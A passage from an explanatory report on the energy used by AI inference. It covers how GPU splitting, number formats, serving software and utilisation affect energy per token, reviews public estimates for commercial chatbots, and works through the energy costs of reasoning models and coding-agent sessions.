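Splitting a job across GPUs can raise its energy use, because the GPUs have to exchange results and two usually take more than half as long as one. Fernandez and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time, on one, two and four GPUs. Two GPUs used 29% more energy than one, and four used 55% more. The four GPUs finished in 39% of the time, which would take about 1.55 times the energy if each drew as much power as the single GPU.

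Chung and colleagues found the same pattern at a fixed batch size. Adding B200s always raised the energy per token, and adding H100s raised it in 93% of cases.

Adding GPUs lowers the energy per token when memory limits the batch size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B almost fills the memory of a single H100, so the server could handle only 64 requests at once. With two H100s it could handle 2,048, and the minimum energy per token fell by 68%. A single B200 already had room for 3,072 requests, and adding a second one raised the energy per token.

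The way a model is divided across GPUs also affects the energy per token. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the GPUs, which then have to exchange results in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU its own group of layers, and each GPU passes its results to the next. Niu and colleagues tested three combinations of the two methods on 16 H100s, with three very large models. Pure tensor parallelism used the least energy under every workload, because long pipelines left some GPUs idle.

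### Why measurements of Llama 3.1 405B disagree

In these tests on very large models, Niu and colleagues report about 40 joules per token under the lightest workload and more than 60 under the heaviest. Caravaca and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1 405B come to about 7 joules per output token for a hundred requests, on an older GPU. Multiplying energy per token by tokens per second gives the average power, which helps to explain the gap:

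| Test | Hardware | Output tokens per second | Energy per output token | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caravaca and colleagues, one request | 16 A100s | 19 | 260 J | 5,100 W |
| Niu and colleagues, heaviest workload | 16 H100s | about 48 | about 60 J | 2,900 W |
| Caravaca and colleagues, 100 requests | 16 A100s | 1,020 | 7.2 J | 7,400 W |

The H100s in Niu and colleagues' test were running far below capacity. Even if the GPUs used all of the 2,900 watts, each drew only about 180 watts, against a rating of 700. They produced tokens at about a twentieth of the speed that Caravaca and colleagues reached with a hundred requests. Niu and colleagues also report about 45,000 joules for a whole batch under the heaviest workload. At 60 joules per token, that is only 750 tokens, or about two or three ordinary chat replies.

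The 16 H100s had enough memory, with about 1,500 gigabytes for a model that needs about 800. Small batches or short replies are a more likely cause. Communication between servers may also have slowed the work, because the H100s were spread across four servers and the A100s across two.

The measurement boundary explains much less of the gap. Caravaca and colleagues counted only GPU energy, and Niu and colleagues may have counted whole servers, but that would usually account for less than a factor of two. The remaining factor of four or more must come from how the machines were used. The 7-joule figure is therefore the better guide to a busy service, and a newer GPU should use even less energy per token.

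### Number format

Models usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Converting the weights to 8-bit numbers, a form of quantization, halves their size, so the GPU fetches less data and has more memory left for the KV cache. The GPU can also do 8-bit arithmetic faster. The most common 8-bit format is FP8.

Niu and colleagues found that FP8 cut the energy per token of Llama 3.1 405B by roughly 30% under all three workloads, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on their prompts. Under the heaviest workload, speed rose from about 48 to 63 tokens a second. At constant power, that increase alone would cut energy per token by 24%, so most of the saving there came from the higher speed.

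Chung and colleagues found that FP8 saved energy only with larger batches:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Range of change in energy | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | 13% to 56% more | 30% more |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | 12% less to 32% more | 1% more |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | 29% less to no change | 11% less |

FP8 adds steps that convert and rescale numbers during each pass. With a small batch, these steps take up a large share of the time. The arithmetic circuits, which are faster in FP8, also have too little work to stay busy, so the GPU wastes more static power.

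Batch size alone can't reconcile the two studies, because Niu and colleagues' GPUs were lightly used, and Chung and colleagues' results would predict a loss under those conditions. Model design may explain the difference. Of the four language models that Chung and colleagues list in both formats, only Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning it uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token. Their detailed example of a loss at small batch sizes is Qwen 3 235B A22B, which uses 22 billion weights per token. Halving the size of the weights therefore saves far more memory traffic in Llama, and the conversion steps are probably a smaller share of its work. Neither study tested this explanation.

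Caravaca and colleagues' results show that much of FP8's benefit can come from using less memory. On one L4 GPU, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B used far more energy than the quantized versions because its weights left little room for anything else. On two L4s, the gap was much smaller.

### Serving software

The software that runs the model determines how requests share the GPU. Fernandez and colleagues compared vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, with plain PyTorch, a general-purpose toolkit for building models. They measured the energy used by batches of various lengths on an A6000 workstation GPU, then used the results to estimate the energy needed for three real records of requests. For comparison, they calculated the ideal energy use, assuming that the GPU always computes at its maximum rated speed.

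| Requests | Average prompt | Average reply | PyTorch, relative to ideal | vLLM, relative to ideal | Saving with vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 257 tokens | 35 tokens | 6.1 times | 1.6 times | 73% |
| Longer conversations | 1,632 tokens | 106 tokens | 5.9 times | 1.6 times | 72% |
| Code completion | 2,511 tokens | 23 tokens | 2.0 times | 1.3 times | 38% |

Code completion probably gained least because it consists mostly of reading long prompts, which keeps a GPU busy even with simple software. The 73% saving is large because the baseline is inefficient, so a company that uses vLLM or similar software already has most of it. The estimates also assume that the operator can wait and sort requests into full batches, which a live chatbot can't do.

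Niu and colleagues compared four serving programs and found a smaller difference. vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM used 25% to 40% less energy per token than Transformers, Hugging Face's general-purpose library. But they used about three times as much energy in prefill, so they save energy overall only when replies are long enough to make up for it.

Some techniques save energy only when the GPU has capacity to spare. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Fernandez and colleagues found that this used up to 29% less energy at batch sizes of 16 or less, but 26% more at a batch size of 128, when the GPU was already busy and drafting tokens that were then rejected added work.

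Software updates can also lower the energy a model uses on the same hardware. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) covers a year of such updates. Older measurements can therefore overstate what a model uses today.

### Utilisation outside the laboratory

Benchmarks keep the GPU supplied with requests, but many real servers are idle for much of the day. Uptime Intelligence, a research group that advises data centre operators, warns in *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) that published energy figures often reflect highly optimised, busy systems. The same hardware can use much more energy per token in businesses that run their own AI servers, where demand may be uneven and idle periods long.

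Idle time raises the energy per token because the GPU still draws static power. The GPU from earlier sections draws 300 watts of static power and another 400 when fully busy. If it produces 3,500 tokens a second at full load, it uses 0.2 joules per token. If it is fully busy for half the day and idle for the rest, it averages 500 watts and 1,750 tokens a second, or 0.29 joules per token. If it is busy for only a tenth of the day, it uses 0.97 joules per token, almost five times what a benchmark at full load would measure. The increase would be smaller for the many GPUs that idle at less than 300 watts.

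Measurements on underused machines overstate energy use when people apply them to large commercial services. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* finds that prominent public estimates based on such conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. In a Hugging Face test, for example, Llama 3.1 70B used 4.91 Wh to produce a 25-token reply on a server with eight A100s, or about 700 joules per token.

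Large providers such as Google keep idle time low by sharing machines among many users. A hospital or law firm with its own server for a few hundred staff can't do this, so its energy per token is probably several times the benchmark figure.

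## Estimates for commercial chatbots

Outsiders cannot directly measure the energy used by the servers behind OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's chatbots. By September 2026 no AI company had published figures comparing the energy use of its models, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Outsiders therefore estimate energy use from observed or assumed values for the number of servers a company runs, the computation needed for a reply, or the speed at which the text arrives. The best-known estimates for an ordinary reply fell from about 3 Wh in 2023 to about 0.3 Wh in 2025, partly because chips and models improved and partly because the assumptions changed.

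### Counting servers, then counting operations

The 3 Wh figure comes from Alex de Vries, a Dutch researcher known for tracking Bitcoin's electricity use, who published it in the journal *Joule* in 2023. He started from SemiAnalysis's estimate that OpenAI ran ChatGPT on 3,617 Nvidia servers with eight A100 GPUs each. If every server drew its rated maximum of 6.5 kilowatts all day, ChatGPT would use

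3,617 × 6.5 kW × 24 h ≈ 564,000 kWh a day

Dividing the estimated energy use per day by 195 million daily requests gives 2.9 Wh per request. This is an upper limit because it assumes that servers draw their maximum rated power around the clock, and they rarely reach that power at all.

In 2025 Epoch AI built its figure up from a single reply by GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. It assumed that GPT-4o uses about 100 billion weights for each token and writes 500 tokens. At two operations per weight, the reply takes

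2 × 100 billion × 500 = 100 trillion operations

An H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion floating-point operations a second. Epoch AI assumed that it reaches a tenth of that in practice, so the reply, which needs about 100 trillion operations, occupies one GPU for about one second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the GPU draws about 1,050 watts, so the reply uses about 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh.

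The assumption that the GPU runs at a tenth of its rated speed affects the estimate as much as any other. The estimate would double to 0.6 Wh at a twentieth of the rated speed and halve to 0.15 Wh at a fifth. The size of GPT-4o is also a guess, since OpenAI has not published it.

EcoLogits, an open-source calculator, estimates energy use with a formula fitted to performance data from other models. Elsworth and colleagues report that it gives 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a 50-token reply. Epoch AI's method would give about 0.03 Wh for the same length.

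### Timing the replies

Jegham and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o's response speed, which any customer can measure, to estimate that a 300-token reply uses 0.42 Wh. But a customer cannot tell from that speed how many other users share the server, which makes the energy per reply hard to estimate.

Suppose two servers each draw 7 kilowatts and send every user 50 tokens a second, but one serves 20 users at once and the other serves 200. Both take six seconds to send a 300-token reply. The first uses 7 joules per token, or 0.58 Wh for the reply, and the second uses 0.7 joules per token, or 0.06 Wh. Anyone estimating energy from response times therefore has to assume a batch size, and that assumption can change the result tenfold.

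Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tested the approach on two small Mistral models, with 7 and 12 billion weights, that anyone can download and that Mistral also sells access to online. The team ran the same 100 prompts ten times on six types of GPU and through Mistral's service. The smaller model took about 5 milliseconds per token on H100 and H200 cards, more than 8 on A100s, and about 6.6 through the service. For the larger model, the service's speed was close to that of the H100-class cards. The team concluded that Mistral probably uses GPUs of this class.

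Timing contributed less to the energy estimate. For the smaller model, the published energy totals are the number of tokens the service produced multiplied by the energy per token on the team's own GPUs, which handled eight requests at once. The totals are accurate only if Mistral's servers also handle about eight at once, and a commercial service would normally handle more. Krupp and colleagues had no energy measurements from Mistral's servers to check the totals against.

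*Token Arena* compared 19 commercial services that run the same open model, GPT-OSS 120B. Their speeds ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second, a factor of 12, but their estimated energy use ranged only from 0.18 to 0.62 joules per token, a factor of 3.4. Some of these services use specialised chips that are fast for one user, so speed alone is a poor guide to energy use when the chip is unknown.

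### The companies' own figures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not say which equipment the figure covers, which models it includes or how OpenAI arrived at it. Elsworth and colleagues concluded that it cannot be compared with other estimates. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* calls the figure "within the realm of reason" because Epoch AI had reached a similar one. But it also quotes Sasha Luccioni, who led the BLOOM measurements, as saying that a rigorous answer would be a range.

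Mistral reported that a 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent, but it did not publish the energy used. The Energy Institute estimated the electricity from this figure, getting 42 Wh at the French grid's 27 grams per kilowatt-hour and 3.1 Wh at the American grid's 368 grams. Both estimates are probably too high because Mistral's figure covers emissions over the whole life cycle. In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton criticizes the disclosures from OpenAI, Google and Mistral for using different boundaries, workloads and units.

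Google's 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini Apps text prompt is the only one of the three estimates with a published method for measuring energy. The measurement includes idle machines and cooling, and is the most complete available. The word "median" is misleading, though. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model that serves the app, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and found the model that handled the middle prompt. The 0.24 Wh is that model's average, not the median of individually measured prompts.

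An invented example shows what this does. Suppose a small model answers 55% of prompts at an average of 0.2 Wh, a medium one answers 30% at 1 Wh, and a large one answers 15% at 5 Wh. The middle prompt goes to the small model, so the published median is 0.2 Wh. The average over all prompts is

0.55 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.16 Wh

If a tenth of all prompts then moved from the small model to the medium one, the median would jump to 1 Wh, while the average would rise only to 1.24 Wh.

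Elsworth and colleagues say they report the median because a few prompts, those with very long replies or sent to little-used models, take a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. That is reasonable if the aim is to tell a typical user how much energy a typical prompt uses. But multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts gives too low a total, because the median doesn't reflect how much energy those few prompts use.

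Google also gives no prompt or reply lengths. The total of 0.24 Wh is 864 joules, or 8.6 joules per output token if the reply is 100 tokens long and 0.86 if it is 1,000. The higher figure would suggest a large or lightly loaded model, and the lower figure a fairly efficient one.

### Google's 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines, which together account for nearly all of the drop.

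Working backwards gives about 7.9 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024, twice what BLOOM used per request in 2022 without batching. That is surprisingly high for a service with many users. The most likely explanation is that the median prompt in 2024 went to a much larger or much less busy model than the median prompt in 2025.

Elsworth and colleagues list smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, among the causes. Google makes these by distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers. If a small model took over more than half of the traffic during the year, the median would have dropped abruptly, as in the invented example, even if no single model had become more efficient. The prompts that moved to the smaller model would still use less energy, but the drop would not mean that Google could run the same model on a thirtieth of the energy. Outsiders cannot tell how much each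 cause contributed to the factor of 23, because Google published neither the mix of models nor the 2024 measurements behind the ratio.

### Microsoft's simulation

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which eight Microsoft researchers published in *Joule* in 2026, takes Epoch AI's approach of building up from the hardware, but replaces the guess about GPU speed with published benchmarks. The energy of one request in watt-hours is

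E = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × P_node × L ÷ TPS

P_node is the power of the whole server in kilowatts, L is the length of the reply in tokens, and TPS is the number of tokens per second that the server produces for all its users together. Dividing P_node by TPS gives kilojoules per token, and multiplying by L gives kilojoules per reply. One watt-hour is 3.6 kilojoules. L excludes the prompt because output tokens use most of the energy, though prompt length still affects the speed.

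Take a server drawing 7.1 kilowatts, a reply of 300 tokens, a speed of 2,300 tokens a second and a PUE of 1.2:

(1.2 ÷ 3.6) × 7.1 × 300 ÷ 2,300 = 0.31 Wh

No single set of values suits every request, so the researchers drew 10,000 random combinations and calculated the energy for each.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Server power | Centred on 70% of the maximum, which is 10.2 kW for eight H100s; mostly between 40% and 90% |
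| Reply length | Median of 300 tokens, with the middle half of replies between 129 and 618 |
| Prompt length | 500 tokens |
| Speed | A curve fitted to benchmarks of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software, with 8-bit numbers |
| PUE | Mostly between 1.05 and 1.40 |

The main result pools three open models with more than 200 billion weights: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. These stand in for commercial models such as GPT-4o, whose size is unknown. The median was 0.31 Wh per request, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

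As with Google's figure, the median is lower than the average. Some replies are much longer than most, so a median of 300 tokens corresponds to an average of about 430. The researchers' total for a billion such requests a day works out at 0.73 Wh each, although that also includes 31% extra for idle machines, networking and uneven demand.

### Checking the simulation

The researchers compared their results with earlier figures, converting them to H100 GPUs and 8-bit numbers where they could. These are the main comparisons for ordinary requests:

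| Source | Product or model | Earlier figure | Microsoft's estimate (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries | Average ChatGPT request | 2.9 Wh | 0.31 Wh (0.16–0.60) |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 0.31 Wh (0.16–0.60) |
| Altman | Average ChatGPT request | 0.34 Wh | 0.31 Wh (0.16–0.60) |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o | 0.30 Wh | 0.31 Wh (0.16–0.60) |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.31 Wh (0.16–0.60) |
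| IEA, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh |
| IEA, 2025 | Mixtral 8×22B | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh (0.03–0.11) |
| ML.ENERGY | Mixtral 8×22B | 0.11 Wh | 0.06 Wh (0.03–0.11) |
| ML.ENERGY | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 Wh | 0.39 Wh (0.19–0.68) |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh (0.05–0.17) |
| ML.ENERGY | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 Wh | 0.09 Wh (0.05–0.17) |
| Caravaca and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 Wh | 0.09 Wh (0.05–0.17) |

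The researchers say that high-profile earlier estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. The two IEA estimates are at the ends of that range (2.25 is 3.6 times 0.63, and 1.25 is 21 times 0.06). The researchers attribute the gap to serving conditions, since the high estimates assumed no batching and no specialised serving software.

The close agreement among the GPT-4o, ChatGPT and Gemini figures is weak evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI and Jegham and colleagues made estimates, not measurements, Altman did not explain his number, and Google measured a different product and included idle machines. The university measurements of open models are a better test because the researchers knew exactly what they were running. Those measurements cover only the GPUs, so comparing them with Microsoft's simulation, which covers the server and the building, requires multiplying them by the usual 1.7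 to 2 to account for everything else. For Llama 3.1 405B, this raises the measured 0.21 Wh to between 0.36 and 0.42 Wh, and the simulation's median is 0.39 Wh. For Llama 3.1 70B, it raises the two low measurements to between 0.07 and 0.10 Wh, and the simulation gives 0.09 Wh.

### The test case: Llama 3.1 70B

Llama 3.1 70B is the best model for finding out why published figures disagree, because several groups have measured it. The highest figure comes from the AI Energy Score, Hugging Face's public ranking. At its launch, the ranking covered 166 models on ten tasks and gave each model one to five stars, according to Salesforce, which helped create it. Each model answers 1,000 prompts on H100 GPUs. The organisers fixed the batch size at one prompt so that every model would face the same conditions.

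Under those conditions, Llama 3.1 70B used an average of 1.72 Wh of GPU energy per request with 16-bit numbers. Microsoft's researchers divided this by 1.7, the average speedup Nvidia reports for 8-bit numbers, to get the 1.01 Wh in the table. That adjustment is doubtful for a single request, since Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit format often saves no energy in small batches.

The comparison is simpler with all numbers kept at 16-bit precision and only GPU energy counted. The AI Energy Score then gives 1.72 Wh, which is 21 to 43 times the 0.08 Wh from Caravaca and colleagues and the 0.04 Wh from the ML.ENERGY benchmark. The tests used different prompts, so reply length may explain a little of the gap. Batching can explain nearly all of it, since batching alone made a 36-fold difference in Caravaca and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 405B.

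The AI Energy Score's result is about right for someone who runs the model alone on rented GPUs, and the low results are about right for a busy service. Multiplying the AI Energy Score's result by the number of people using ChatGPT would therefore overestimate the service's energy use. Tests at batch size one are also limited as a way to rank models, because the order of two models can change when the batch grows, as it did for Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Small.

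### How far to trust 0.31 Wh

All eight authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and would benefit if people believed these services use little energy. The paper declares this, and it also warns policymakers against "alarmist claims drawn from narrow benchmarks". However, its calculation uses public data on open models, so anyone can repeat it with other assumptions, and the university teams whose measurements support it do not work for Microsoft. Google's paper was also written by company employees, but nobody outside the company can repeat its work.

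The speeds are a stronger reason for doubt than the authorship. They come from benchmarks that Nvidia published for its own chips and software, running at full load. For Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s, with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token replies, one Nvidia source gives 2,050 tokens a second and another gives 3,662. At the higher speed, each reply would use 44% less energy. A commercial chatbot probably runs below either speed for much of the day, since it has to answer quickly and cannot always fill its batches. The researchers also treated power and speed as unrelated, but when they tested linking the two, the median rose by only 3%.

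The assumed prompt of 500 tokens is short for a chatbot, because each new message includes the whole conversation so far and users attach documents. With 5,000-token prompts and 500-token replies, Llama 3.1 405B reaches only 480 to 579 tokens a second in the same benchmarks, which gives 2.0 to 2.5 Wh in the equation. Servers that keep the earlier conversation in the KV cache avoid much of this extra work. The researchers acknowledge that their treatment of long prompts is limited.

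Models have also grown. The 0.31 Wh estimate is based on three models from 2024 and 2025, the largest of which, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion weights. Open models now have as many as 2.8 trillion.

### CLEER and the models of late 2026

The most ambitious attempt to cover current commercial models is CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, which the Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026. Luccioni founded this research and advisory company with Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce. The two also created the AI Energy Score, and CLEER drops its restriction to one request at a time. It has four steps:

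1. Testing: measure more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, while varying the hardware, batch size and serving software. This took over 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens.
2. Mapping: match each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is closest.
3. Projection: read the closed model's energy per token off the power curves measured for those open models.
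4. Distribution: express the result as a range.

Curves measured on open models partly make up for not knowing a closed model's batch size. Suppose a 7-kilowatt server running an open model can give 50 users 80 tokens a second each, or 150 users 40 tokens a second each. It uses 1.75 joules per token in the first case and 1.17 in the second. If a similar closed model gives each user 60 tokens a second, its energy per token probably lies between those two figures.

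That reasoning fails if the closed model runs on different hardware. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. The Sustainable AI Group treats Gemini separately because nobody outside Google can measure a TPU's energy use directly. The group starts from Google's published figure for accelerator energy and adjusts it for each model's speed, so the doubts about Google's median also apply to its Gemini estimates. It calibrates its other estimates against the few figures companies have disclosed, so agreement between CLEER and those figures does not independently confirm either.

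Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses the same number of tokens for every model, so its comparisons don't account for some models generating more tokens than others. Its default PUE, which users can change, is the American average of 1.45. This makes the total a third higher than it would be with Google's fleet average of 1.09.

The estimates for models doing the same task differ by more than a factor of 30. According to Heatmap News, the estimate for a company's most capable tier (Opus at Anthropic, Sol at OpenAI) is on average almost four times that for its light tier. Anthropic's models had the highest estimates, Saporiti (2026) reported in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* for the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. A mapping error would affect that ranking more than the broad gap between large and small models, which is consistent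 with direct measurements of open models.

CLEER found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This is compatible with Google's 33-fold fall, because Google's figure is for the median prompt, and smaller models can take over such prompts while the most capable ones keep growing.

Saporiti noted in October 2026 that even CLEER did not yet cover GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Writers who need an energy figure for an ordinary reply still use 2025 figures, which describe models that have since been replaced. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026), for example, used 0.34, 0.24 and 0.3 Wh at the end of October.

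Another way to estimate the footprint of the newest models is from their prices. The software developer Hadley Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, started with an open model, Kimi K3, on a server with eight Nvidia GB300 GPUs. He added the GPUs' rated power, 11.2 kilowatts, to 1.5 kilowatts for everything else. This probably overstates the server's energy use, since Microsoft's researchers assumed about 70% of the maximum. To extend the result to the commercial models he uses, he assumed that environmental impact rises in proportion to price. CLEER's comparisons suggest that this assumption holds only roughly, because the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five pairs.

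One of the few per-request figures from a company that serves a current model is also for Kimi K3. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) puts a typical request at 0.4 grams of CO₂ in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas. The hardware is identical, so the 2.8-gram difference must come from the electricity supply. If the Texan grid emits about as much as the American average of 368 grams per kilowatt-hour, and Sweden's emits very little, the request used roughly 8 Wh, about 25 times the usual figure for a chatbot reply. Berget AI sells model access to developers, whose requests probably contain far more tokens than a question typed into a chatbot.

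## Reasoning, agents and video: tasks that use much more energy

An ordinary chat reply uses about 0.3 Wh, partly because it is only a few hundred tokens long. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its replies can run to thousands of tokens, and energy use rises faster than reply length.

### Reasoning replies

Chung and colleagues compared reasoning and chat on B200 GPUs, using each model's most efficient setting. With reasoning on, replies to hard problems averaged 6,988 output tokens and 4,625 joules of GPU energy (1.3 Wh). Chat replies with reasoning off averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules. The reasoning replies were about ten times as long but used about 25 times as much energy.

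Qwen 3 32B can answer either way, and comparing its chat and science replies at the same batch size as well separates the causes of the gap:

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Chat | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per reply | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Energy per token, 128 requests at once | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token, largest batch that fits | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
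| Energy per reply | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

With 128 requests in each batch, a reasoning token took 1.5 times as much energy as a chat token, since the GPU rereads a longer KV cache to produce it. Chat replies also leave enough memory for a batch of 512, which cuts their energy per token by another factor of 1.4. Together these account for the whole gap:

11 × 1.5 × 1.4 ≈ 23

The reasoning replies in this test answered graduate-level science questions, while the chat replies answered everyday messages that need less reasoning. Switching reasoning on for the same question would therefore not necessarily multiply the energy by 23.

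*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft simulation study, includes a long-query case with a median reply of 5,000 tokens instead of 300. The median energy was 3.91 Wh, 13 times the standard figure, and the middle half of the results fell between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. Energy rose more slowly than reply length in this simulation, but faster than reply length in Chung and colleagues' measurements. The benchmarks behind the simulation stop at 4,000 output tokens. Beyond that point the simulation holds the server's speed constant, although a growing KV cache slows real servers. The researchers acknowledge that this probably underestimates the energy of very long replies.

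The median also doesn't show how much energy the longest replies use. If 10% of one billion daily requests were long, the simulated daily total would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The average long request would then use roughly 10 Wh, including the allowance for idle machines.

### How an agent multiplies the work

An AI agent is a program that runs a model in a loop to complete a task. The model calls a tool, for example to run a command, read a file or search the web. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context (all the text the model reads) and sends the model another request.

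Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, counted the loops that agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash took to complete different tasks. Answering a question from a document collection took 2 or 3 loops, and web research took 6 to 14. Programming tasks ranged from 7 loops for writing a single function to 37 for finding and fixing a fault in a large existing codebase.

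Each request includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each loop adds 2,000. The thirtieth request contains 68,000 tokens, and the 30 requests contain 1.17 million in total, so the server has handled each token about 17 times on average.

Keeping the KV cache between requests avoids most of the repeated prefill, but the amount of data the GPU reads from that cache still grows with the context length multiplied by the reply length.

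*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, covering 42 sessions, 752 tasks, 3,723 requests and 993 million tokens. Cached text made up 94.8% of the tokens and the model's own output only 0.4%, so the model reread about 260 tokens for each one it wrote. The cached context per request grew only 1.4-fold within a task but about fivefold over a session, from 70,000 tokens to 372,000, so most of the text the agent reread came from earlier tasks.

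A typical request in this record had about 154,000 tokens of context and a 389-token reply. With the KV cache of Llama 3 70B, at 327,680 bytes per token, the GPU would read

389 × 154,000 × 327,680 bytes ≈ 20 trillion bytes

At 11.68 picojoules per bit, the H100 memory figure used earlier, reading it takes about 1,800 joules, or 0.5 Wh. That is more than an ordinary chat reply uses in total, and it excludes the energy the GPU uses for arithmetic. A model with a more compact cache would need less.

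### The energy of a coding session

Published energy figures for commercial coding agents are calculated by multiplying recorded token counts by an assumed energy per token, because the providers publish no measurements. The assumption about cached tokens affects these estimates most.

Vartziotis and colleagues made two estimates of energy use over the same ten weeks. The EcoLogits calculator, which ignores context length, gave 9.9 kWh. Their own formula, which adds the energy of reading the cache, gave 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh depending on the assumed model sizes. Cache reading made up about 90% of the server energy in the formula's estimate. The formula's memory factors come from short requests to models with at most 72 billion weights, but the group applied them to far longer contexts and to models assumed to have up to 200 billion weights. When they replaced those factors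 with the H100's energy per bit at full memory speed, the low estimate fell from 105 kWh to 33 kWh. They place their own figures at or near the high end of the plausible range.

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, did a similar analysis of his own Claude Code use in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached. He assumed that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price, and tested 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits. His central estimate was 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh for each prompt he typed, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh across methods and assumptions.

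He compares his sessions with an estimate by the software developer Simon Couch, whose median session was much shorter. These are the figures per session, with the last column worked out from the others:

| Session | Requests | Tokens | Energy | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median | 24 | 0.6 million | 41 Wh | 0.25 J |
| The Climate Brink, median | over 100 | about 10 million | 600 Wh | 0.2 J |
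| Vartziotis and colleagues, average, EcoLogits | about 90 | 24 million | 240 Wh | 0.04 J |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, average, own formula | about 90 | 24 million | 5,900 Wh | 0.9 J |

The fifteenfold gap between Couch's and Hausfather's estimates comes almost entirely from the length of the sessions, since their energy per token is nearly the same. That agreement is weak support for the per-token figure, because one of Hausfather's methods used Couch's factors. At Hausfather's rate, the engineer's 993 million tokens would take about 53 kWh. The lower memory figure also suggests tens of kilowatt-hours, so 10 kWh and 248 kWh both look like poor estimates for those ten weeks.

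The estimates also differ in what they include. Hausfather's figure is for data centre electricity and leaves out his laptop. Vartziotis and colleagues count the GPU and the rest of the server and apply a PUE of 1.2, but leave out idle machines, the tools the agent runs and the storage of the cache between requests. Sustainable AI Group uses a wider boundary for CLEER's agentic sessions, covering accelerators, host servers, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution. It takes its workloads from public records, including a set of coding-agent sessions called AgentX, and offers three session sizes. Because every model gets the same tokens, the results don't reflect the energy an agent would save by needing fewer steps.

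Token counts taken from Claude Code's logs can be too high or too low. The logs repeat the usage record for every part of a reply, and Hausfather found that adding up the lines overstated the token count by a factor of 2.2. When the main agent hands work to a helper agent, the main agent's log records only the helper's last request, which understated the helpers' tokens by a factor of ten in the engineer's record. Correcting the undercount raised the energy estimate by only 5%, because the agent delegated little work and mostly to a small model.

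Users can change how much energy these tasks use considerably. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for every task would have cut the engineer's energy use by up to 61%, though the agent would sometimes have had to find lost information again. They also estimate that Anthropic's large Opus models use about ten times as much energy as its small Haiku model for the same tokens. A task's energy use is harder to know in advance. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), models' predictions of how many tokens they would use on a programming task correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use.

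### The computers that run the tools

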